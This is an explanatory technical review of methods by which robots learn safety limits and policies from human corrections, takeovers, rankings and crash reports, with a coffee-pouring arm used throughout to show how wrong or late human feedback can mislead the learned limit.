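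In the drone game, the learned limit matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept climbing as it approached, and players made most of their corrections near that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the same drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. The success rate would not show that the learned limit was missing the other edges.

### What one wrong push does

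The direction condition requires each push to point less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest improvement. Half of all directions qualify, but a mistake is permanent. Suppose that in the coffee example the first push wrongly goes towards the hand. The remaining range is then 0 to 16 centimetres, which excludes the true value of 21.5. Even if every later push correctly points away from the hand, the estimate climbs from 8 to 12, 14 and 15, and never passes 16. A later mistake does much less damage. If only the fifth push were wrong, the remaining range would be 20 to 21 centimetres, and the error would be at least half a centimetre.

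Xie and colleagues say wrong corrections were the main reason for failure in their user studies. In one failed drone trial, the player pressed "up" by mistake at the beginning and never got the drone back on course. In the games, the robot updated its limit after every correction. Averaging several pushes before each update would help, since four pushes away and one towards still average out to "away".

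The published method can recover only by starting again. An undo button would be simple to build, because each correction adds its own inequalities and the robot could delete the latest ones. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the direction condition slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, but they haven't tested either idea.

A later method from the same group can tolerate mistakes. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects answers in batches and keeps any weights that agree with enough of them. If at most two of ten answers are wrong, the robot keeps weights that agree with at least eight, so it never discards the true weights. On a simulated walking task with 30% wrong answers, the method scored 417, compared with 277 for a standard method and 473 for a planner given the true reward. But it learned rewards from rankings,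 and a program supplied the answers. If the method were used for corrections, the robot would act on a faulty limit until the batch was complete, and the pouring task took only about seven corrections in total.

### What a late push does

Even a push in the right direction can remove the true limit if it comes late. If each extra centimetre of distance adds $c$ to the task cost, the planner minimizes $cd - \gamma\ln(d-\theta)$ and chooses

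$$d = \theta + \frac{\gamma}{c}.$$

Suppose $\gamma/c$ is 2 centimetres. With an estimate of 16 centimetres, the arm plans to pass 18 centimetres from the hand, and the person pushes it away. The direction condition correctly rules out values below 16. But under the timing condition, the 18-centimetre plan counts as safe, which rules out every value of 18 or more, including 21.5. Further pushes move the estimate towards 18, and the arm eventually passes about 20 centimetres from the hand, still inside the person's limit.

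The push may not even seem late, because the timing condition applies to the plan and the arm itself might still be 40 centimetres away when the person corrects it. With a stronger barrier, such as one where $\gamma/c$ is 8 centimetres, the arm would plan to pass at 24 centimetres, and the timing condition would correctly narrow the range to between 16 and 24 centimetres.

Xie and colleagues started both games with weights that kept the robot away from the obstacle, which makes the first plans more likely to be safe but doesn't guarantee that later ones will be. If the coffee arm's range were 0 to 64 centimetres, its first estimate would be a cautious 32. One push towards the hand would lower the top of the range to 32, and the next estimate would be 16 again.

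There is some evidence, from one person, that people do correct early. Jin and colleagues had a newcomer who had practised in a simulator teach a real drone to fly through a gate, which took three corrections. On the third flight, the drone came so close to a pillar that its automatic stop triggered, but the newcomer had already pressed the right key.

If the robot has already left the safe region, Xie and colleagues' algorithm relies on an emergency stop, which sends the robot back to a safe starting point without changing the weights. This avoids a false cut, but the robot then tries again with the same limit, so the person has to correct it earlier or stop it again.

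The person's margin can also differ from the planner's. Suppose the person's limit is 21.5 centimetres, but they push until the arm passes at 26.5. If the planner's margin, $\gamma/c$, is 8 centimetres, the robot learns a limit of 18.5. The arm keeps passing at 26.5 centimetres until someone makes delivery more urgent and $\gamma/c$ falls to 2. It then passes at 20.5 centimetres, which is closer than the person's limit, even though the learned limit hasn't changed. Xie and colleagues found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference, but their simulated person always used the same $\gamma$ as the planner.

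### The test for a wrong feature set

The robot can also fail because no weights in its starting box fit the person's limit. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining space then shrinks onto the edge of the box, provided that suitable weights exist somewhere outside it. After $K-1$ corrections, their algorithm reports a problem if any weight is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its lower bound $c_l$ or upper bound $c_u$:

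$$\min_j \min\big(|c_l[j]-\theta_{K-1}[j]|,\; |c_u[j]-\theta_{K-1}[j]|\big) \le \epsilon.$$

If the person wants 40 centimetres and the range ends at 32, the estimates go 16, 24, 28, 30, 31 and so on towards 32, and the test detects the problem. In the pendulum simulation, a box that was too small caused the algorithm to stop after seven corrections, with its estimate close to the edge.

A missing feature is harder to detect. Suppose the person accepts 10 centimetres when the cup is level but wants 25 when it is tilted, and the robot's only feature is distance. The person pushes the arm away when the cup is tilted and the estimate is 16. They push it closer when the cup is level and the estimate is 24, and again when it is 20. The remaining range is 16 to 20, which contains neither of the distances they wanted. This range is far from both ends of the original one, so the test does not detect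 the problem. It would miss the wrong first push and the late push for the same reason.

With 20 features, people are also unlikely to make enough corrections for the test to run. The pouring arm had features for the gripper's height and tilt but none for the water, because Xie and colleagues found it difficult to write a limit in terms of the water. A full pot spills at a smaller tilt than a half-empty one, so a tilt limit taught with one amount of water could be wrong for another.

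## Learning from human takeovers, including late ones

A push only shows the coffee arm which way to move. When a supervisor takes over to steer a swinging cup around someone's hand, the recording also shows one complete way to avoid the hand. Most methods use these recordings to train a better policy, not to learn a safety limit. They still matter for safety because each relies on an assumption about why the person stepped in.

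### HG-DAgger

The simplest way to learn from a person's actions is behaviour cloning. The person does the task many times, and a network learns to choose the same action in the same state. The method's weakness is that small errors compound. If a robot arm drifts two centimetres off the demonstrated path, it reaches a state no demonstration covers, so its next action is less reliable and it drifts further.

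DAgger, a method from 2011, reduces this problem by asking the person for the right action in states that the robot itself has reached. But the person doesn't have full control of the robot, which, as Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, gives them less feedback on their own actions. Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger (2019), short for human-gated DAgger, lets the person take over whenever they like and keep control for as long as they need. The robot then imitates the person's actions by minimizing

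$$-\mathbb{E}\big[I(s)\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\big],$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and $I(s)$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. If the person controls 50 steps of a 1,000-step run, the other 950 steps contribute nothing. The robot learns how to steer away from the hand, but not that swinging towards it was a mistake.

### Treating the moments before a takeover as bad

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL, 2020) also learns from the steps that HG-DAgger doesn't use. It assumes that the robot was doing something wrong just before the takeover and behaving acceptably when nobody stepped in. A classifier learns a penalty from these two groups of steps, and the policy learns to keep the penalty low while imitating the person's actions. Spencer and colleagues used EIL to teach a small racing robot to drive around a rectangular track.

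The method needs a window of steps that defines "just before" a takeover. Suppose the coffee arm runs at ten steps per second and starts to tilt the cup two seconds before the takeover. With a window of five steps, 15 of the 20 tilted steps count as acceptable. With a window of 30, ten harmless steps count as bad. No fixed window suits a supervisor whose reaction time varies from half a second to three seconds.

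### PVP4Real

PVP4Real, which Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) describe in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, learns from takeovers on a physical robot while it drives. It starts with an untrained network and uses no task reward. Every 0.2 seconds, the program does the following:

1. It reads the robot's sensors, and the policy proposes an action $a_n$.
2. It checks whether the person is taking over. If so, the robot carries out the person's action $a_h$. Otherwise, it carries out $a_n$.
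3. It stores the step in one of two memories, depending on who was in control.
4. It draws equal numbers of steps from both memories and updates the policy and a value network $Q$, which scores actions.

During a takeover, the value network learns to give the person's action a score of 1 and the robot's rejected proposal a score of −1. For all steps, it also learns to make the score of an action match the discounted score of the best action in the next state:

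$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This second rule spreads the scores to steps without a takeover. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores and to imitate the person.

If a loop checks for a takeover every 0.2 seconds, a takeover may not take effect for almost that long. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels up to 20 centimetres in that time, so an emergency stop should bypass the loop.

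Peng and colleagues trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive down a corridor 2.5 metres wide using colour and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads. They then ran 20 trials of each test and compared the results with those of behaviour cloning on a similar amount of human data.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
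|---|---|---|
| Drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Pass a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop when a person suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

A failure could be a collision or getting stuck. With only 20 trials, even the perfect score for sudden stops is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In another task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person who made a sharp turn, which nobody had done during training. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with PVP4Real but failed every time with behaviour cloning. These tests on physical robots don't show whether PVP4Real is better than HG-DAgger or EIL, though it did outperform EIL in a driving simulator.

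The rule that spreads the scores can raise the score of a bad action that leads to a takeover. Suppose the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, a bad swing brings the cup close to someone's hand, and the person takes over. The person's action there scores about 1, so the rule pulls the score of the bad swing towards 0.9. That score would be reasonable if the robot had already learned the person's response, but early in training it hasn't.

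*Q-OIL* avoids this problem by using two value networks. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds a bonus to the person's actions but takes the value of the next state from the first network, so the bonus never spreads back to the steps that led to the takeover. In a simple grid world, a learner with only one network overvalued almost every state it had visited and got stuck.

### Reinforcement learning with takeovers on real arms

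Imitation alone limits a robot to roughly what its supervisor can do. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, combine takeovers with a task reward so that the robot can improve on poor human actions. Their method, SiLRI, estimates the person's average action $\beta(s)$ in each state and how much the person's actions vary, $\sigma(s)$. It then maximizes the reward subject to

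$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma(s),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how tight the constraint is. The robot must stay close to the person's action where the person is consistent, and has more freedom where they are not.

A network sets the weight $\lambda(s)$ on imitation in each state. Imitation makes up $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the training objective, and expected reward makes up the rest. On a cabinet-opening task, the average weight quickly rose above 1 and then fell to about 0.3, so imitation's share dropped from more than half to about 23%.

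This constraint is not a safety limit and could loosen where one is needed. For example, one supervisor might keep the cup 15 centimetres from people's hands and another 40. Their actions would then vary a lot near a hand, so SiLRI would give the arm more freedom there to pursue its reward for fast delivery.

Zhao and colleagues used SiLRI to train two types of arm on eight tasks, with 20 demonstrations and 40 to 65 minutes of training per task. In 15 trials per task without human help, the robot closed a bin 15 times, hung a decorative knot 15 times, picked up a spoon 13 times and pushed a T-shaped block into place 10 times. When someone moved the objects during the trials, those counts fell to 14, 8, 12 and 7. A robot trained with HG-DAgger closed the bin 14 times normally, but only once when someone moved it. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate during training fell to 40% as the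 supervisor added more clumsy takeovers, while SiLRI's reached 100%.

*Q-OIL*, from November 2026, reports how much of the training people had to do. A two-armed robot started with a large pretrained policy, and reinforcement learning taught it small corrections to that policy's actions. Like Q-OIL, the comparison method combined imitation with reinforcement learning, but it had no bonus for human actions.

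| Task | Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | *Q-OIL* | 10.7% | 7 of 10 |
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | Comparison | 23.8% | 3 of 10 |
| Put a bottle in a backpack pocket | *Q-OIL* | 18.1% | 15 of 30 |
| Put a bottle in a backpack pocket | Comparison | 25.2% | 0 of 30 |

A lower share of human control means less work for the supervisor, but not necessarily a safer robot, because the supervisor stepped in when the robot got stuck or failed to make progress.

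### When the takeover comes late

A late takeover teaches the robot to escape danger but not to avoid it. If the supervisor grabs the joystick when the cup is already next to someone's face, the arm learns to pull back, but it will probably make the same approach again.

Zhu and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026. They assume that the person keeps a running total of the robot's recent errors and takes over at step $t$ if

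$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha.$$

Here $c^*$ is the error the person sees at each step, $w$ is how far back they look, and $\alpha$ is how much error they tolerate, which is lower for an attentive supervisor than for a distracted one.

Suppose the cup drifts towards a hand with an error of 0.1 per step, and the person looks back 30 steps. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 takes over at the 11th step, and someone with an $\alpha$ of 2 at the 21st. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 3.5 never takes over, because the total covers only 31 steps and can't exceed 3.1. A sudden error of 4 would make all three take over immediately. In this model, a distracted supervisor is therefore most likely to miss slow drift.

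The robot can't observe $\alpha$, but people usually know afterwards how late they were. The method, called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks them to choose one of four labels:

| Label | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, a large slowdown, or a missed chance to finish |
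| 3 | A critical state in which the run would end without immediate action |
| 4 | The robot has crashed, or the person took over too late to save the run |

LfDI uses these labels to compare short segments of driving. If one segment ended in a takeover with label 3, its total error was above 3. If another had no takeover while the supervisor's threshold was 2, its total error was at most 2, so the first segment must be worse. But if the takeover had label 1 and the segment without a takeover had a threshold of 3, either could be worse, so LfDI doesn't compare them. Unlike EIL, LfDI doesn't have to assume that every step in a window was bad.

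A network then learns a cost for each step that agrees with these comparisons. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total costs it gives to two segments, the model's probability that segment $i$ is worse is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}.$$

For totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 88%. Training raises the probability for each known comparison. The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so it doesn't determine the absolute level of the costs. To set that level, LfDI adds random noise to the person's actions and trains the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the person during takeovers and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

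People supervised simulated cars on three kinds of road. The table shows the share of test drives that ended early because the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

| Road | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

LfDI's large advantage on the highway may be partly due to the amount of data, since people took over more than 2,200 times there. It also learned from extra drives that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically received label 4. Without those drives, 50% of its highway runs ended early. To collect similar data on failures, a real coffee arm would have to spill coffee.

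LfDI also depends on supervisors reporting honestly how late they took over, which may be harder after a real accident. During training, Zhu and colleagues gave supervisors a target delay and raised it as the car improved. When LfDI used these targets instead of the delays supervisors reported, 58% of highway drives ended early.

To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, using datasets of equal size. A program performed the takeovers because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control. The termination figure rose from 2.14 with short delays to 4.33 with average delays and 6.69 with long ones. The paper gives no unit for these figures, so the threefold increase is more informative than the values themselves. All of the experiments on delay were in simulation, so nobody had to take control of a heavy machine moving towards a person.

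### Why people take over

The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* often took over for reasons other than danger. In the steps before a takeover, the robot's progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed, although its action at the moment of takeover was about as good as at other times. If the supervisors were told to watch for a lack of progress, that may have influenced the result.

Only 17% of takeover segments moved towards the goal as quickly as a trained reference policy would have, and 30% moved away from it. But these figures, like the earlier finding that the human action was often no better than the robot's, measure only how soon the task is likely to be finished. A supervisor who took a longer route to keep a cup away from someone's hand would score badly.

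This creates a problem for any method that treats takeovers as safety labels. Suppose the coffee arm slows down near a person's hand, and the supervisor gets tired of waiting and moves the cup in faster. HG-DAgger would copy the faster approach, and EIL would also mark the cautious slowing as bad. The arm would learn to be less careful around hands, even though the takeover had nothing to do with safety.

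*Q-OIL*'s model of stalled progress predicts takeovers better than a model based on the quality of the current action. On new data, it caught 61% of takeover steps, but only about one in six of its takeover predictions was correct, compared with about one in 12 for random guessing.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied when people correct a real robot arm, using data from 120 participants who watched it put coloured blocks into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm, guide it by hand and let go, and it then planned a new path. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following prepared motions, some of which led to the wrong hole. In 7,435 trials, participants corrected the robot 3,585 times, and many waited until near the end of the motion.

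The direction and efficiency of the motion helped to predict when people would step in, and the predictions improved when the distance to the goal was left out. As soon as someone grabbed the arm, timing also helped the robot to predict where they were taking it, except when the analysis included the corrections that came latest. But once the person had let go, timing didn't help the robot to learn the exact range of acceptable positions. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the task was too simple, since people usually released the arm almost exactly at the goal. Still, a safety limit needs that precision, and there is little evidence so far that timing can provide it.

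Researchers also disagree about how trust affects the timing of interventions. Zhu and colleagues assume that people wait longer as a robot improves because they expect it to recover on its own. In an earlier analysis of the block study, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to intervene earlier when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. Both could be true, since someone may watch a capable robot closely for an hour but stop paying attention over a month. A learner that assumes one pattern could misinterpret interventions that follow the other.

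### Why no takeover doesn't mean safe

A supervisor may do nothing because they are distracted, hope the robot will recover, or have been told to wait. SiLRI's operating procedure includes such an instruction. After a first severe deviation, such as moving in a completely wrong direction, the supervisor lets the robot explore until time runs out. They step in earlier on the next attempt only if the same deviation happens twice in the same place. Meanwhile, fixed limits on the gripper's position keep the arm inside a small workspace. This is a sensible way to teach a task, but EIL would count the whole deviation as acceptable behaviour.

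Even a perfectly attentive supervisor can leave a dangerous action unmarked. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action may not prompt an intervention itself but may lead to states where one is unavoidable, such as when the arm approaches too fast to stop. The learner can trace the danger back to that action only if its data include what usually follows.

A simple remedy would be to ask people for the reason for each takeover as well as the delay. After a run, the supervisor could mark each takeover as "dangerous", "too slow" or "wrong object", and only the "dangerous" takeovers would be used to learn the safety limit. LfDI's four labels don't separate these reasons, because a slight slowdown and a slight swerve can both receive label 1.

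### Modelling the decision to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to infer more from takeovers by modelling the decision behind them. They assume that a person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do. If $Q$ measures how good an action is, the chance of a takeover is

$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')] - c\big),$$

where $a_h$ is the person's preferred action, $a'$ is the action they expect from the robot, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

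Suppose the supervisor's action is worth 3, they expect the robot's action to be worth 1, and $c$ is 1. The chance of a takeover is then $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If a clumsy joystick raises $c$ to 3, the chance falls to 16%, so the supervisor usually lets the robot continue even though its behaviour is just as bad. The model can account for this, but a method that treats every moment without a takeover as approval can't.

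MILE trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it on a real arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole. The starting policy had learned from 120 demonstrations but couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three runs each, the policy succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods improved little. In a separate study with ten people, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover.

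MILE's model uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do. A supervisor who wrongly expects the arm to brake near a hand won't intervene, and MILE will count this as evidence that the arm's approach was acceptable.

### Showing the supervisor what comes next

People would need to guess less if they could see the robot's plan. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, forecast a simulated car's next ten steps, or one second of driving, and draw the path on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to a crash.

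The method also learns more from each takeover. It assumes that the person would still prefer their action to the robot's in the next few predicted states, and trains the policy on all these preferences. If someone steers left to avoid a parked car, the robot learns to prefer left over straight ahead at several points closer to the car, without driving to them. Looking too far ahead adds false preferences, since a gentle turn that works now may be too weak a second later. In the driving tests, looking four steps ahead worked best.

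With real people supervising, the trained car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. People controlled the car for 29% of training steps, down from 49%. For real vehicles, Cai and colleagues propose a simple forecasting model that assumes everyone else stays still. A similar forecast for the coffee arm would show a clear path until a child reached for the cup.

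In November 2026, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues extended previews to real robot arms in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. The supervisor wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path in the room. During a takeover, the policy keeps proposing movements without carrying them out. The method pairs each rejected proposal with what the arm actually did next from the same position. This avoids assuming that one human action suits several future states.

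The team compared this method with HG-DAgger on four tasks, including putting a carrot in a pot and closing the lid. After five runs with corrections per condition, average success for one type of policy was 70.3% with this method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a larger pretrained policy, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. Robots trained on early takeovers also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away from an object when nothing had gone wrong.

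Each preview covers 1.5 seconds, and the robot makes a new plan every half second. If successive plans contain the same mistake, it first becomes visible between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before it happens. With a reaction delay of 0.8 seconds, the supervisor has 0.2 to 0.7 seconds left. The coffee arm needs about 0.3 seconds to brake gently from 0.5 m/s, so even an attentive person would sometimes be too late. A new plan can also introduce a mistake in its first step, without any warning. The preview gives people more time on average, but it can't replace a speed cap or an automatic stop.

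If the supervisor always takes over a second before trouble, the recordings also contain few states close to the danger and few examples of how to escape it. A robot that later ends up in such a state, perhaps because someone moved unexpectedly, has little relevant experience. The team could collect examples of these states and escapes in a simulator, or with an empty cup and a dummy's hand, where a late takeover does no harm.

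## Learning from rankings and crash reports

People rank the coffee arm's runs after they end, so their reaction time doesn't matter, but any spill has already happened. Rankings therefore suit faults that do little damage, or trials with an empty cup and a dummy in the chair.

### What a ranking leaves out

Most methods give each run a *utility*, a number for how much the person likes it. They assume that the person usually, but not always, prefers the run with the higher utility. The chance of preferring run A to run B is

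$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/c}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the utilities and $c$ describes how inconsistent the person's answers are. This S-shaped curve is a sigmoid, and researchers call the formula the Bradley-Terry model. LfDI uses it to compare segments of driving, and here too only the difference between the two numbers counts.

Adding the same number to every utility leaves every probability unchanged, so utilities of −1 and −3 give the same probability as utilities of 3 and 1. Suppose one run passes 12 centimetres from someone's hand and another passes 6, and the person wants at least 20. They prefer the first run, and the robot correctly learns that it is better, but more rankings wouldn't reveal that both runs are unsafe.

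A safe/unsafe label supplies the missing level. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) connect the label to the same utility through a threshold $\beta$:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - r)/c_o}}.$$

Here $c_o$ describes how inconsistent the labels are. If $\beta$ is 0 and $c_o$ is 1, the person labels a run with utility 3 unsafe 5% of the time and a run with utility −1 unsafe 73% of the time. The labels distinguish the two pairs of runs that the rankings could not tell apart.

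Learning a single utility from both rankings and crash reports puts preference and safety on one scale, so every unsafe run must have a lower utility than every safe one. If someone ranks a fast delivery that came slightly too close above a slow one that kept its distance, their rankings will contradict their safety labels.

### Tuning the safety filter of a four-legged robot

Cosner and colleagues used rankings and labels to tune a safety filter on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to a goal. It located the obstacles with cameras. The filter uses a control barrier function $h$, based on the distance to an obstacle and the direction the robot is facing. It permits a command $v$, which sets the walking speed and the turning rate, only if

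$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \varphi G^2 + a + b\|v\|.$$

The first term on the right comes from the ordinary barrier condition, and a larger $\alpha$ lets the robot approach obstacles faster. The other terms add safety margins. $G$ measures how strongly the robot's commands affect $h$, and $\varphi$ sets a margin for legs that don't follow those commands exactly. $a$ and $b$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the obstacles, and the margin from $b$ grows with the size of the command.

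The user watched three trials per round, ranked them and labelled each one safe or unsafe. An algorithm called safety-aware LineCoSpar then chose the next three settings from a grid of 13,310 combinations. After a first round with random settings, it works as follows:

1. It fits a *Gaussian process* to all the answers so far. This statistical model assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, and gives each setting an estimated utility $\hat r$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$.
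2. It draws a random line through the best setting so far. To keep the computation manageable, it considers only settings near that line and settings the robot has already tried.
3. It keeps only the settings for which $\hat r + \lambda\sigma > \beta$. Cosner and colleagues set $\lambda$ to −0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.
4. It draws three random utility functions that fit the answers, and picks the best remaining setting under each. This leads the robot to try both promising settings and uncertain ones.

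An estimated utility of 0.3 passes the test in step 3 if the uncertainty is 0.4, because 0.3 − 0.2 is above 0. It fails if the uncertainty is 0.8. A setting passes if it has at least a 69% chance of being safe under the model, so the robot may try settings with a 30% chance of being unsafe. A cut-off of 95% would require a $\lambda$ of about −1.64.

Cosner and colleagues accept this risk because the filter still gives some protection whenever its settings are above zero, so they treat an unsafe setting as undesirable rather than catastrophic. In 50 runs on artificial utility functions, lower values of $\lambda$ led to fewer unsafe trials and barely slowed the search, so a more cautious choice might have had little downside.

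The user's preferred settings changed at each stage. The first row of the table shows settings that the team derived from a safety theorem.

| Settings | $\alpha$ | $\varphi$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the theorem | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 |
| Preferred after 30 simulated rounds | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Preferred after 7 more rounds indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Preferred after 3 more rounds on grass | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

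The 40 rounds came to 120 trials, 30 of them on the real robot. In simulation, the team shifted the measured position of each obstacle by 10 centimetres to imitate camera errors. The simulated robot stayed safe with the settings from the theorem but made no progress towards the goal, while with the user's settings it walked between the obstacles. The search caused only minor violations. The indoor and outdoor rounds each continued until the user was satisfied.

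The rankings also led to settings that let the robot get closer to obstacles. For a robot walking straight at an obstacle, $G$ is 1 and the filter halts the robot when $h$ falls to $(a+\varphi)/\alpha$. This stopping point is 37 cm before the limit with the settings preferred after simulation, 25 cm with those preferred after the indoor rounds, and 10 cm with those preferred after the outdoor rounds. The final $\alpha$ of 5 was the highest value in the search, so the user might have chosen settings that let the robot get even closer if the search had included higher values.

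### What remains of the guarantee

The theorem behind the filter has two requirements. The margins $a$ and $b$ must be large enough for the worst error in the obstacle positions, and the legs must follow the filter's commands to within an error $\delta$. The robot then never goes further past the limit than

$$\frac{\delta^2}{4\alpha\varphi}.$$

The user's final $b$ of 0.02 is about 1/24 of the estimated 0.485. Even a very cautious user couldn't have chosen the estimated value, because the search only went up to 0.05. The smallest sufficient $b$ is proportional to the position error. If the estimate assumed an error of 10 centimetres, as in the simulation, a $b$ of 0.02 covers only about 4 millimetres, and the value preferred indoors, zero, covers no error.

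The paper may list the two estimates in the wrong order, though. According to the formula in its proof, $a$ must be at least $\alpha$ times the position error. For an $\alpha$ of 2 and an error of 10 centimetres, that is 0.2, but the paper lists 0.0651. If the estimates were instead 0.485 for $a$ and 0.0651 for $b$, the user's $b$ would cover an error of about 3 centimetres. The final settings would still not meet the theorem's condition for a 10-centimetre error, because an $\alpha$ of 5 requires an $a$ of at least 0.5 and the user's value was 0.4.

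The part of the guarantee that concerns the legs also became weaker. Cosner and colleagues use a $\delta$ of 1 as an illustration. At that value, the robot could go 14 centimetres past the limit with the settings preferred after simulation and 50 centimetres past it with the final settings. A $\delta$ of 1 is pessimistic for a robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s. With a $\delta$ of 0.2, the robot could go 2 centimetres past the limit with the final settings, but even this figure holds only if $a$ and $b$ cover the position error.

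The user instead had direct evidence that the robot coped with ordinary conditions, which was little help in judging rare errors. If the cameras badly misplaced an obstacle in 5% of outdoor trials, the user would have a 63% chance of seeing no such error in nine trials, and would then have no reason to ask for a larger margin.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by measuring the cameras' error, calculating the smallest $a$ and $b$ that cover it, and letting rankings change the settings only above those minimums. The theorem would then apply to any settings the user chose. If the robot still got stuck at the minimums, the team would need better cameras or more space between the obstacles.

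### CrashPBO

A user can also report failures without a threshold. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduces CrashPBO, which ranks every crashed trial below every successful one. After four successes and two crashes, this rule adds 4 × 2 = 8 comparisons to the ones the user made. The model then gives low utilities to settings near the crashes, so the search tends to avoid them. The algorithm doesn't compare crashes with each other, and at least one of the first two trials must succeed.

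This rule has no numbers to tune, and it works with any method for choosing the next trial. But unlike safety-aware LineCoSpar, CrashPBO never excludes a setting, so it can still try one that is likely to crash if the possible improvement is large enough.

Menn and colleagues first tested CrashPBO on artificial functions in which about half of all settings crashed. They allowed ten trials per parameter and compared each new trial with the best one so far. The standard method crashed in 30% of trials and CrashPBO in 11%. CrashPBO also found slightly better settings.

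The size of the reduction depends on how the trials are paired. When both trials in each comparison were new, the standard method crashed in only 18% of trials and CrashPBO in 12%. CrashPBO's lowest crash rate was 39% below the standard method's lowest, which is still a useful improvement.

Another method in the comparison, SafeOpt, tries only settings it calculates are very likely to be safe. When its assumptions about the function were correct, it rarely crashed, but the settings it found were no better than those from random search. When those assumptions were wrong, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, which does not guarantee safety.

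The team then used CrashPBO on three robots. One was the Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that swings a hanging rod upright. Another was the Mini Wheelbot, a self-balancing unicycle robot that the user steered with a joystick.

| Task | Parameters | Trials | Failures with CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone backflip | 2 | 15 for each of three people | 2 or 3 per person |
| Pendulum swing-up | 3 | 20 | 4 |
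| Pendulum swing-up with a 5-gram weight | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Wheelbot, figure of eight | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Wheelbot, ramp | 4 | 20 | 3 |

The three drone users each got a different backflip, one small, one round and one fast, without having to describe what they wanted. Avoiding crashes also saved them time, since a typical trial took 75 seconds with a crash and 25 without one.

Only the pendulum experiments compared CrashPBO with other methods. Without the weight, the standard method failed to swing the pendulum up in eight of 20 trials and random search failed in nine. With the weight, the standard method failed in eight and random search in 12. Each figure comes from a single run of the method, so luck could explain much of the difference. For instance, one of the two starting settings failed in the CrashPBO run but succeeded in the standard run.

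Menn and colleagues let users report any trial they strongly dislike as a crash. In the pendulum experiment without the weight, the user reported four swings as too aggressive, in addition to the four failures in the table. On the ramp, all three crash reports were for turning too slowly. This is convenient for tuning, but the reports don't describe a safety limit. If someone reported both spilled coffee and slow deliveries as crashes, the arm would learn to avoid both spills and slow movements near people's hands. Separate buttons for "dangerous" and "unacceptable" would prevent this.

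The robot also has to crash for CrashPBO to learn where crashes happen. At the 11% crash rate from the artificial functions, a 40-trial search over four settings would include four or five crashes. Menn and colleagues define a crash as something the robot can recover from, and state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. A burned hand doesn't fit that definition, so the arm would still need a speed cap and an automatic stop, or the cup would have to hold cold water.

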